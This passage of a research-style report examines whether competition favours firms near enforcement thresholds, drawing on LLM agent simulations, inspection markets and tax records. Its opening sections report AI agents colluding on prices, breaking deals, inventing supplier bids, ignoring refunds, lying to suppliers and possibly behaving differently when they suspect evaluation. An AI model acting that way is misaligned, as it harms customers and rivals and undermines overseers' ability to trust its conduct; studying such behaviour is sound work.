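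*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning with a penalty. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers set prices over 300 rounds for a product that cost 1 to make. Independent sellers would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist controlling both would charge about 1.93. The table shows the results when the instructions told the sellers not to undermine profitability. When the instructions instead pointed out the benefits of a lower price, the sellers charged 1.40 on average, even without a regulator.

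| Intervention | Average price in the last 50 rounds | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages taken out of profits | 1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 0 of 7 |

Damages grew for as long as a seller overcharged, and each round the simulated regulator deducted them in proportion to the chance of detection. The agents didn't know the formula and saw only lower profits. Garra searched their written plans and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. An agent can move toward a threshold without knowing that it exists, like the seller with the faulty battery meter. The sellers ended about 2 percent above the competitive price, which fits the factory under the graduated charge, which had no reason to keep a safety margin. Because the study used one model and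 seven runs per condition, the ranking of the interventions is more reliable than the exact prices.

Adding a third seller lowered prices more than either the warning or the damages did, even though that seller didn't try to undercut anyone. Its arrival also lowered the competitive price, to about 1.38. Collusion is an awkward test of the claim, because a firm that colludes needs its rivals' cooperation, whereas a firm that pays bribes or dumps waste gains at their expense. These two studies are good evidence that penalties change what agents do and that warnings have less effect, but they can't show that a firm closer to the threshold would take customers from a cautious one.

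### A vending business without a rulebook

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, several models run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, buys stock from suppliers, sets its own prices and can email, trade with and send money to its rivals. An agent that can't pay the fee for ten days in a row is eliminated, and the rest compete on profit. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) checked 52 archived sets of instructions and found that none encouraged or discouraged deception or collusion.

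Three models competed in the round of July 24, 2026. According to TechFeed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were.

All three sellers bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The cut reduced Sol's gross profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64, so selling 2 percent more bottles would more than make up for it.

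Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. It also credits Opus 5 with the highest balance, $11,182, but that was its average when it ran a machine alone. The count of broken agreements is a poor measure of misconduct, because under competition law the offense is agreeing on a minimum price, and a seller who then undercuts that price benefits customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes plainly dishonest conduct by Opus 5, which invented bids from suppliers and ignored requests for refunds.

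Conduct varied a good deal between releases from a single developer, so knowing who made a model is not much help in predicting how it will behave. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and the testers found no cases of the deception they had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The deception returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Fable 5 was also the only model to start price-fixing in a round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

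Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied misconduct in the same kind of simulation with 20 models, some working alone and some in markets of four. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports that agents passed off defects as normal variation to avoid refunds and invented company policies against returns. Three agents formed a cartel they called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which collapsed when one caught another undercutting the agreed prices. Agents paid for every token they used, and some stopped considering refund requests to save money. Individual agents made this change themselves, whereas a similar charge in Pilgrim and colleagues' market changed conduct only through repeated bankruptcies.

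Some of this misconduct doesn't depend on competition, since a model can refuse a refund without having a rival. The models also couldn't have been adjusting their conduct to an enforcement threshold in their instructions, because the instructions set no rule. The vending results show what released models do for profit when nobody tells them where the limits are. These results don't establish how the same models would behave if a marketplace inspector tested their claims, though the purchasing study suggests that this would vary by model.

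### Lies and mistakes

Soltes told the Gazette that the misconduct was deliberate. Li and colleagues worked with Andon Labs on a larger count and found less evidence of intent. They examined 2,583 emails between agents, written by 13 models over 20 simulated years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified each email, and a program compared factual claims with the simulation's records. Together, the model and the program flagged 12.6 percent of emails as false, manipulative, threatening or collusive. Two other judge models flagged 11.5 and 10.4 percent.

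About two-thirds of the flagged emails made false factual claims, mostly that a payment or delivery had taken place. When Claude read the agents' recorded reasoning, it found no stated intention to mislead behind the 131 false claims it could check, but it did find one behind 33 of 87 other flagged emails, mainly proposals to collude. The records contain only summaries of the reasoning, so the true numbers could be higher. Still, many of the false claims look like carelessness. Agents that wrote about a payment or their stock had usually not checked the relevant record just beforehand. If every false claim was a mistake, the share of misconduct falls to 4.4 percent.

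The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Soltes was talking about refunds and price-fixing, which are hard to do by accident. An agent that gets its goods by wrongly believing it has paid earns as much as one that lies, so selection doesn't depend on intent.

Li and colleagues also compared how twelve of the models did alone and among competitors. Average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 in competition. Nine models earned less in competition and three earned slightly more, while survival showed no consistent pattern. Competition reduced average profit, as it does in Shleifer's and Thanassoulis's arguments. But the comparison can't show whether competition also worsened conduct, because a lone agent has no competitors to write to.

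Under Shleifer's argument, agents whose income was falling should misbehave more. Li and colleagues found no such link, but they could test it on only 196 emails, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. The odds of misconduct were about 1.6 times as high for agents that were short of stock, and about 1.65 times as high when the other party had recently sent a flagged email. The odds fell by roughly 10 percent with each simulated month, whereas one would expect them to rise if agents were learning over the year that misconduct was profitable.

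### Did the rule-breakers earn more?

Andon Labs also has each model run a vending machine alone and publishes its average balance over five simulated years, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Two models known for deception, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, have done well there. Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism. Opus 5 averaged $11,182, which was a record. The better-behaved Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. An owner who looked only at balances would have kept Opus 4.7, which is the kind of selection the claim describes.

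The results with rivals suggest the opposite. In July, Sol beat Opus 5 while breaking far fewer agreements, although Sol proposed the price floor. According to Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes GPT-5.5, that model beat Opus 4.7 in April with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman was citing Andon Labs' results, as Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports.

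Comparing two models can't settle the question, because models differ in many ways besides honesty. Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench, a separate test, so it may have been a weaker model. In the broadest comparison, Li and colleagues ranked twelve models by what each earned alone, as a measure of capability, and found almost no correlation (−0.07) between that ranking and how often each model sent flagged emails. More capable models did not single out weaker ones either. This is evidence against the idea that the best earners behave worst, but twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

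A better test would run one model many times, forbid it to lie or fix prices in half of the runs, and compare the balances. If the restricted agents earned about as much, an owner would have little reason to prefer unrestricted ones. The simulated customers would also need to remember how they were treated, because a seller that refuses a refund can lose that buyer's future purchases. A simulation that leaves this out will make cheating look more profitable than it is.

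### Whether the agents suspected a test

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says it is unclear whether the models recognize the vending business as an experiment, Vending Times reports. This matters because an agent that suspects a test might behave unusually well because it thinks it is being watched. It might also behave worse, if it treats the exercise as a game in which bluffing a supplier harms nobody and the only aim is the highest score.

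Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes the model as "scared of getting caught". If this is right, Opus 4.8 was responding to an expected punishment, but it may have expected its evaluators to catch it rather than anyone inside the simulation. In that case, it might show less restraint in a real shop that nobody was examining.

Okamoto and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by presenting the purchase as an ordinary workplace chat. They didn't measure whether this worked, so the models that always obeyed the command may have done so partly because they suspected a test. Suspicion is a less convincing explanation for Gemini and Gemma, because a model trying to impress an evaluator would be unlikely to recommend the forbidden supplier and add that the fine was worth paying.

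## Experiments with people and the market for inspections

The vending simulations couldn't show whether competition worsens conduct. Experiments with people can test this by giving two groups the same task and adding competition for only one of them.

### Forty-five designs for one question

Earlier experiments of this kind gave conflicting results. In the best-known one, by Falk and Szech, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs cast doubt on that finding.

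Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, ran 45 experimental designs at once. They invited research teams to propose online experiments, chose 50 of the 95 proposals at random, and received working software from 45 teams. Each team decided what counted as competition and as moral behavior, but had to use real money and could not deceive anyone. Huber and colleagues then recruited 18,123 people and randomly assigned each to one design, in a version with or without competition. Each design had about 400 participants from the same pool, so the results couldn't differ because the designs drew different kinds of people.

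In one design, people solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, at £0.10 per correct answer. Those in the competition got another £0.70 if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent. The team measured how much people exaggerated their scores. In another design, people in groups of 25 competed for £10 in a dull computer task and then decided how much of a separate £0.50 to give to charity.

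On average, competition made behavior worse by about 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. This effect is very small. If behavior follows a normal curve, a randomly chosen person from the competition group would behave worse than one from the control group about 52 times in 100. Excluding four designs in which the two groups had different dropout rates lowers the average to about 0.06.

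The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Eight designs gave at least some evidence that competition worsened behavior, two gave evidence that it improved behavior, and the other 35 showed no clear effect. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects are normally distributed, competition would improve behavior in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment, such as the one with the mouse, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

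The claim about edge conduct is more specific, predicting harm where misconduct helps people win, as in the puzzle contest but not in the charity one. Misconduct could affect who won in 26 of the 45 designs. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between these and the rest, but 45 designs are too few to detect a modest difference.

The participants competed briefly and online against strangers, which may have made them care less about winning. The experiments also measured only how competition changes the people who compete. In the market-share calculation, edge factories took over without any factory changing its conduct, so competition can have a small effect on individuals and still have a large effect on a market.

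### Late parents and a small fine

Okamoto and colleagues compared their purchasing agents to parents at Israeli daycare centers. Those parents had no rivals, but their behavior shows how people respond when they don't know what an enforcer will do. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten private centers in Haifa for 20 weeks. The centers closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract set no penalty for lateness.

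At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. At the start of the seventeenth week, they dropped the fine without giving a reason. The table shows the average number of late pickups per center each week.

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First four weeks of the fine | Last four weeks of the fine | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
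|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

Late pickups more than doubled under the fine and hardly fell when it ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, and the data fit both. In the first, parents had worried that a center might do something serious, such as expel the child, if they were late too often. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, about what a babysitter charged for 30 to 40 minutes. Parents tested this over several weeks, found that nothing else happened, and had no reason to expect anything worse once the fine was gone. In the second explanation, parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favor that they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. They kept treating it as a service after the price fell to zero.

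If the first explanation is right, the parents had been careful to avoid being late because they could only guess at the penalty, and the announcement removed their uncertainty. A regulator that publishes a schedule of mild fines could then get less compliance than one that leaves people guessing. The fine in this study was small, so the result is not a general argument against fines. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

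### Garages that inspect their own customers

Unlike the daycare centers, which had little reason to ignore lateness, an inspector who depends on the people being inspected has a reason to be lenient. Many governments license private firms to do inspections and let those who need a certificate choose among them, so the firms compete for customers who want to pass.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied car emissions testing in New York State, which licenses garages to do the tests and fixes the price. At the time, a test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage couldn't attract drivers by charging less, but it could attract them by passing cars that should have failed. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory predicts that competition worsens conduct in such a market.

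Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. After they adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood, each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Because about 7 percent of cars failed, this is equivalent to passing one in 80 cars that would otherwise fail. They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have been failures if no facility had had a competitor that close.

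Garages also lost business when they failed cars. The owner of a failed car was 11 percent less likely to return for the next year's test, and most garages earn far more from repairs than from tests. Service and repairs for one common model, a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, cost over $2,200 a year, about half of it gross profit. The risk of punishment was modest by comparison. In 2010 the state revoked the inspection licenses of 66 garages and suspended those of 109, together less than 2 percent of facilities.

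Garages choose where to open, so the link between competition and pass rates might have another cause, and Bennett and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out. But the pattern is hard to explain without competition for customers:

- Some 442 facilities tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and couldn't lose customers. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages.
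- Competition had almost no effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.
- The effect was confined to cars from 2000 or earlier, for which the testing rules left more room for manipulation.
- Garages in their first year responded to competitors at least three times as strongly as established ones. Where they had no competitors nearby, they were stricter than established garages.

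The newcomers' behavior fits Thanassoulis's argument that firms with less to lose misbehave more. Many of them may have had little future business to protect, since about 40 percent stopped testing within a year.

This is fairly direct evidence that misconduct increases with the number of rivals and that a strict firm loses customers. However, a garage that knowingly passes a failing car has broken the law, so this misconduct is fraud rather than conduct at the edge of the rules. Bennett and colleagues also don't show whether lenient garages outgrew strict ones over time.

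### From one inspection station to two

The effect in New York may be small because most garages there already had competition. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*) studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. About half of the areas have only one firm, and the government held tenders to add a competitor in 13 areas. The researchers followed the same cars and stations over time, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old.

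When a competitor entered, a car's chance of passing its whole inspection at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. The increase was largest where a station had been alone. It began at least six months before the new station opened, which suggests that existing stations were building a reputation for easy passes in advance.

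This explains why studies of crowded markets find little effect of competition. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they also found almost no effect, although its test records show clear signs of misreporting. Counting competitors is a poor way to find out whether competition caused cheating in a market where most firms already cheat.

Leniency does not necessarily increase the stations' profits. In a simple example based on the model by Barahona and colleagues, two stations share 90 drivers and charge a fixed price of $30. If only one station is lenient, it attracts 60 drivers, while the other 30 accept a strict test because the line is shorter. Suppose the risk of losing its license costs a lenient station $6 per inspection. The table shows what a station earns.

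| | Rival is strict | Rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Strict station | $1,350 | $900 |
| Lenient station | $1,440 | $1,080 |

Each station earns more by being lenient, whatever its rival does, so both end up with $1,080 instead of the $1,350 they would earn if both were strict. A company that owned both stations would keep them strict, because drivers would have nowhere else to go.

More enforcement helps only if it is strong enough. If the risk of being lenient costs a station $9 per inspection, two strict stations will stay strict, but two lenient stations will also stay lenient, because a station that became strict alone would lose too many drivers. Strictness is more profitable regardless of what the rival does only if that cost is above $10. A market where leniency has become normal may need tougher enforcement to become honest than it would have needed to stay honest. Chilean officials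 already visit each station about once a week, but they have trouble detecting manipulation.

Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single operator chosen by competitive tender. They found about 20 percent more fine-particle pollution at monitoring stations after a competitor entered, but no change in the number of traffic accidents. Inspections became 26 percent faster, which could mean better service or less careful testing.

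### Readings just below the limit

Lenient inspectors also make bunching harder to interpret. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that the number of recorded car emissions results dropped sharply at the legal limit. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing immediately passed. Someone who saw only the records might have concluded that drivers were keeping their cars just clean enough to pass.

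A second measurement can show whether a car or factory passed inspection because it was clean or because the inspector was lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, arranged second measurements for industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

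For two years, Duflo and colleagues changed the system for a randomly selected group of about half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in this group and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate auditors also earned more. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also rechecked some of the plants that had stayed under the usual system.

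The table shows how many readings for airborne particles were between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Changed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported only 7 percent of plants as over the limit, while the rechecks put 59 percent over it. The plants' real emissions were widely scattered, so the bunching just below the limit was largely invented by auditors rather than produced by plants carefully reducing their pollution to that level. Auditors may have chosen figures just below the limit because such reports attracted less attention than very clean ones. If a test of the claim relies on bunching, it therefore needs measurements from someone the firm doesn't pay.

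Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from more honest firms joining the program.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from ending the plants' choice of auditor, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that pay mattered too, but they did not assign the bonus at random. Fixed pay or rechecks might have had little effect if plants could still look for a more lenient auditor.

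### Where the plants reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, plants under the changed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 percent of readings are capped.

Yet the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so plants far over it had a strong reason to clean up, while those slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report. One would expect this pattern if plants respond to the level that triggers harsh penalties rather than to the legal limit.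 It suggests that honest inspection alone won't bring firms down to the limit if the regulator tolerates small breaches.

The trial by Duflo and colleagues, like the studies of car inspections, concerns the market for inspectors, which helps determine where the threshold is. If phone sellers could choose who tested their batteries, a tester that passed batteries at 80 percent would win business from one that failed them below 85. Even if the marketplace suspended every seller that failed a test, buyers would still get worse batteries. Duflo and colleagues didn't compare plants with many rivals to plants with few, so their trial doesn't test whether competition among polluters reduces margins.

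Assigning a tester to each seller would remove that pressure. Barahona and colleagues similarly propose that the government assign each driver to a station in cities where a single inspection company is politically impossible. Drivers who wanted a different station would pay a tax or swap stations with another driver.

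## Tax records: thresholds, competition and market share

In the Gujarat trial, most of the bunching below the pollution limit disappeared when independent engineers took the readings. Tax records have a similar weakness because firms largely report on themselves. But the records cover thousands of firms over many years, and researchers have used them to look for all three patterns the claim predicts: bunching, smaller margins under stronger competition, and growth for firms at the edge.

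### Spanish firms just below €6 million

In 1995 Spain's tax authority set up a Large Taxpayers Unit to monitor firms with annual revenue above about €6 million. Firms on either side of that threshold face the same tax rates and file the same paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified. A firm breaks no rule by growing past €6 million, but the authority becomes more likely to discover anything the firm has been hiding.

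Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, examined financial statements from 1995 to 2007 and found a clear excess of firms just below the €6 million threshold. To estimate how many firms would have been there anyway, they counted firms in revenue bins about €60,000 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the threshold. There were more firms than the curve predicted just below the threshold and fewer just above it. They chose the range of omitted bins so that the surplus roughly equaled the shortage, which assumes that the threshold led firms to change their revenue but put none out of business.

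The surplus can be converted into euros. Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms for every €10,000 of revenue, and there are 940 more firms below the threshold than it predicts. Those firms must have come from a stretch above the threshold that would normally hold 940 firms, which is €94,000 long. The study estimates that firms in this range lowered their revenue by that amount on average, or about 1.6 percent.

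Many firms, however, did not respond to the threshold. About two-thirds of the firms predicted to be in the first €100,000 above it were still there. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that the firms that did respond lowered their revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000.

Those firms might have sold less or only reported less. Their spending on materials and wages helps distinguish the two. A firm that holds back its sales is more productive than others of its new size, so it spends less on both per euro of revenue. A firm that hides sales still has to buy the materials and labor behind them, so both look large relative to its reported revenue. If it also invents purchases and pays some wages off the books, its materials spending looks even larger and its wages look smaller.

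| What the firms below the threshold are doing | Materials as a share of revenue, going from below to above | Wages as a share of revenue, going from below to above |
|---|---|---|
| Selling less | Rises | Rises |
| Hiding sales | Falls | Falls |
| Hiding sales, overstating materials and understating wages | Falls | Rises |
| Observed | Falls from almost 80% to 78% | Rises from 10% to 11% |

The data match the third pattern, so a good part of the bunching was probably evasion. They rule out that every firm was really selling less, but they don't show what share of firms were. Another possible explanation is that firms with many employees bunch less because they find it harder to hide sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this because sectors with larger workforces didn't bunch less, although a comparison between sectors could miss differences within them.

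Bunching was strongest among firms that sell to other businesses. Metal manufacturers and transport companies lowered their reported revenue by €110,000 to €150,000 on average, compared with €60,000 to €70,000 for retailers, restaurants and hotels. Business customers record their purchases to claim a tax credit, so an auditor can check the seller's records against the buyer's. Diners seldom keep receipts, so extra auditors make less difference at restaurants. Restaurants may well evade more tax than metal manufacturers and still have less reason to keep their reported revenue below €6 million.

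Average reported taxable profit jumps from 5 to 6 percent of revenue at the €6 million threshold and is steady on both sides, even far from it. Firms with revenue of €4 million therefore seem to understate their profits too, but they have no need to bunch below the threshold because they aren't closely monitored anyway. An investigator who looked only for bunching would miss most of this evasion.

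### Multinationals just below €750 million

Since 2016, multinational groups with revenue above €750 million have had to report their profits and taxes by country to tax authorities, which at first kept these country-by-country reports confidential. Hugger (2024), in *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting*, found that more groups had revenue just below the threshold after the rule began than before. The increase was larger among groups with more to lose from reporting, such as private companies. An earlier version, Hugger (2019), also found a larger increase among groups that could adjust their revenue more easily.

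Other researchers disagree about whether groups do this. Bajgar, Janský and Tuinsma (2025), in *Tax Compliance of Multinationals and Industry Concentration in the European Union*, looked for a jump in the number of groups at the threshold. They found no clear sign of one and note that most earlier tests didn't either. But they had only 665 yearly observations within €100 million of the threshold, so they could easily have missed a modest jump. Hugger's comparison of the years before and after the rule seems better suited to finding one.

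The bunching in Spain is hard to dispute. It fits the claim in one important respect, because firms adjusted to the chance of detection rather than to any legal limit on their conduct.

### Whether rivals increase avoidance

Research on competition and tax avoidance is mixed, as Martin, Parenti and Toubal (2023) explain in *Corporate Tax Avoidance and Sales*. Cai and Liu found in Chinese data that firms avoided more tax when competition increased, as the claim predicts. Kubick and colleagues argue that firms with more market power avoid more tax, which is closer to the opposite.

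Both could be right if the firms were using different methods. Suppose a subsidiary in a tax haven saves a company tax equal to 10 percent of its profit, but costs €2 million a year for lawyers and staff. The subsidiary is worthwhile only if the company earns more than €20 million a year. If new rivals reduce its profit from €30 million to €15 million, it should close the subsidiary. Paying part of the wages in cash needs no such spending, and a firm that can barely cover its costs may start doing it when a rival cuts prices. Competition would then reduce expensive forms of avoidance and increase cheap ones, including outright evasion.

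The comparisons also differ. Stronger competition in an industry may push struggling firms to avoid more tax, while the industry's leader still avoids more than any of them. The leader may also have gained its market power partly by avoiding taxes. That possibility matters most for the claim, because it would be an example of selection.

### How a lower tax bill can raise sales

A lower tax on profit doesn't by itself give a firm a reason to cut its prices. The price that brings in the most profit before a 35 percent tax also brings in the most after it. A firm that pays only 20 percent should charge the same price and keep more of its profit. It may reinvest that profit, as the edge factories did, but the lower tax doesn't directly raise its sales.

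Avoidance affects prices when the tax saving grows with each unit sold. A multinational might buy parts from its own subsidiary in a haven at an inflated price, so that every part it uses moves some profit to where the tax is low. In the model by Martin and colleagues, a unit costs c to make, the tax rate is t, and the firm manages to deduct θ times its real costs. It then sets its price as if a unit cost

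c × (1 − tθ)/(1 − t).

If a unit costs $60, the tax rate is 35 percent and a firm overstates its costs by 2 percent, the firm acts as if the unit cost $59.35. In a market where a 1 percent price cut raises a firm's revenue by about 3 percent, the firm's revenue would rise by 3.3 percent. If every firm did the same, market shares would not change.

### Audit rates as a test of cause

Large firms may avoid more tax because they have more subsidiaries and better advisers. To test whether avoidance also makes firms larger, Martin and colleagues needed something that changed how much tax firms avoided and affected their sales in no other way. They used the chance of an audit by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority.

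The IRS publishes audit rates for eight classes of company, grouped by assets. Martin and colleagues adjusted for each class's usual rate and each year's overall rate, to isolate whether the IRS had audited a class, such as mid-sized companies, unusually often in a particular year. They argue that this remaining variation came largely from fights in Congress over the IRS budget, not from the companies' performance.

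They then followed thousands of listed US firms from 1994 to 2017. For each four-year period, they took the tax each firm paid, subtracted 35 percent of its profits (the official rate), and divided the result by its assets. When audits were unusually rare for a class of firms, those firms paid less tax by this measure, and their sales were higher at the end of the period.

The main estimate, which is based on audits, is that a firm that reduces its taxes by 1 percent of its assets sells about 5 percent more. The simple correlation between avoidance and sales is about half as strong. If that correlation existed only because large firms avoid more tax, the estimate based on audits should be closer to zero than the correlation, but it is larger.

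Martin and colleagues also write that moving from the 90th to the 10th percentile of their tax measure raises sales by about 0.7 percent, which is probably a slip. Given their estimate, so small an increase would put the two percentiles only 0.14 percent of assets apart, but the average industry leader and the average smaller firm already differed by about 0.7 percent of assets in 2014–17.

The audit test has two weaknesses. An audit can hurt sales directly by taking up managers' time, and the effect becomes statistically unclear in the most demanding version of the test, which compares each firm only with itself over periods of six or eight years. But another test supports the same conclusion. After two US rule changes in 1997 and 1998 made tax avoidance easier for multinationals, their sales rose by about 14 percent relative to those of domestic firms, though growing world trade could explain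 some of that increase.

### How much market share moved

Martin and colleagues then estimated what combined market share the four largest firms in each industry would have had in 1994 if they had avoided as much tax as the leaders did in 2017. On average, it would have been 0.3 percentage points higher. Their actual share rose by about 5 points between those years, so the growth of avoidance explains about 6 percent of the increase. The table gives some of the larger industries.

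| US industry | Change in the top four firms' share, 1994–2017 | Part explained by avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | +2.7 points | +0.8 |
| Computers and electronics | +15.0 points | +1.5 |
| Online and other nonstore retail | +38.2 points | +4.6 |
| Machinery | +9.6 points | −0.5 |
| Food and beverage stores | +44.3 points | −0.3 |

Tax avoidance did not contribute to the large rise in concentration among food stores. Martin and colleagues point out that both large and small grocers operate inside the United States, which leaves them few ways to avoid tax. Amazon dominated nonstore retail, and tax avoidance was not the only cause of its growth.

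Martin, Parenti and Toubal gave a much larger figure in a 2020 version of the study, *Corporate Tax Avoidance and Industry Concentration*. They estimated that average concentration would have been 8.3 percent lower in 2017 if firms had avoided no tax, which would reverse about two-fifths of the 25 percent rise since the mid-1990s. The two results differ partly because the later version counts only the increase in avoidance after 1994. The version of *Corporate Tax Avoidance and Sales* that a management journal accepted makes the more cautious claim that avoidance contributed to concentration in "several key industries".

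### The same test in reverse

If avoidance helps firms grow, making it harder should reduce their sales. Bajgar and colleagues tested this with the country-by-country reports, which made aggressive tax planning easier to detect. They compared European groups above €750 million with smaller groups in the same countries and industries, using data from 2007 to 2021.

After the rule began, the tax rate of the large groups rose by 2.8 percentage points relative to the others, compared with the 1 to 2 points found in earlier studies. The large groups' sales fell by 5 percent relative to the others, or about 1.8 percent for each point of extra tax. The drop took several years to appear, which is plausible if the tax affects sales through prices and investment. In industries where all eight of the largest firms had to report, those firms' combined market share fell by 2.6 percentage points relative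 to industries where none did.

Other changes that affected large companies after 2016 could explain some of this, so Bajgar and colleagues also compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. Sales growth was lower above the threshold, as expected, but the estimates are erratic. The gap is 33 percentage points for groups within €47 million of the threshold and 6 points for those within €200 million, and the second figure could be due to chance. The comparison supports the direction of the effect but provides very little evidence about its size.

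The firms that avoided the most tax may have escaped much of this pressure. *Effects of Corporate Transparency on Tax Avoidance* finds that the reports mainly raised the tax rates of moderately aggressive groups. The rates of the most aggressive groups, which had subsidiaries in known havens, changed only a little. A rule that makes detection more likely can therefore restrain moderately aggressive firms while leaving the most aggressive ones with a larger advantage over them.

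This and the American audit data are the closest that tax records come to showing selection for edge conduct. Avoidance seems to cause growth, and large firms seem to avoid more tax, so each would reinforce the other. But neither study measures how close a firm is to being punished. A low tax bill can come from an aggressive scheme or an ordinary tax break, although the American result holds after adjusting for research spending. The audit test is more relevant here than the average tax rate because it picks out the avoidance that firms take up when inspection is rare, which is probably the avoidance nearest the threshold.

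A harder problem is that multinationals have options their domestic rivals don't. A local manufacturer without foreign subsidiaries can't move profits to Bermuda, however little it fears the tax office. When it loses customers to a multinational that can, the multinational's size and reach explain its gain at least as much as its willingness to operate near the legal limit.

### Savings that firms leave unused

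Many firms pass up money that seems easy to get. If competition strongly favored firms that took every available saving, firms that don't should be scarce by now.

During the years that Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez studied, Spain also offered small firms a corporate tax rate 5 percentage points below the normal rate. A firm slightly over the revenue limit could have qualified by postponing a few sales, but firms did not bunch below that limit. Similar firms went to considerable trouble to stay out of the Large Taxpayers Unit, so they evidently could adjust their revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez take this contrast as a sign of how costly firms thought closer monitoring would be. But the limit for the lower rate also moved from €1.5 million to €8 million over the period, so firms had less time to get used to it.

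The firms that stayed just above €6 million gave up more. On average they reported about €60,000 more in taxable profit than they would have under lighter monitoring, which cost them €19,500 in corporate tax. Reporting slightly less revenue would have spared them this. Not all of that saving would have been lawful, since it depended on understating profits, but it was available and two-thirds of the firms in that range didn't take it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez suggest several reasons:

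- A firm that hides sales needs a second set of books and employees who will keep quiet.
- It has to turn away customers who want to pay by card or bank transfer.
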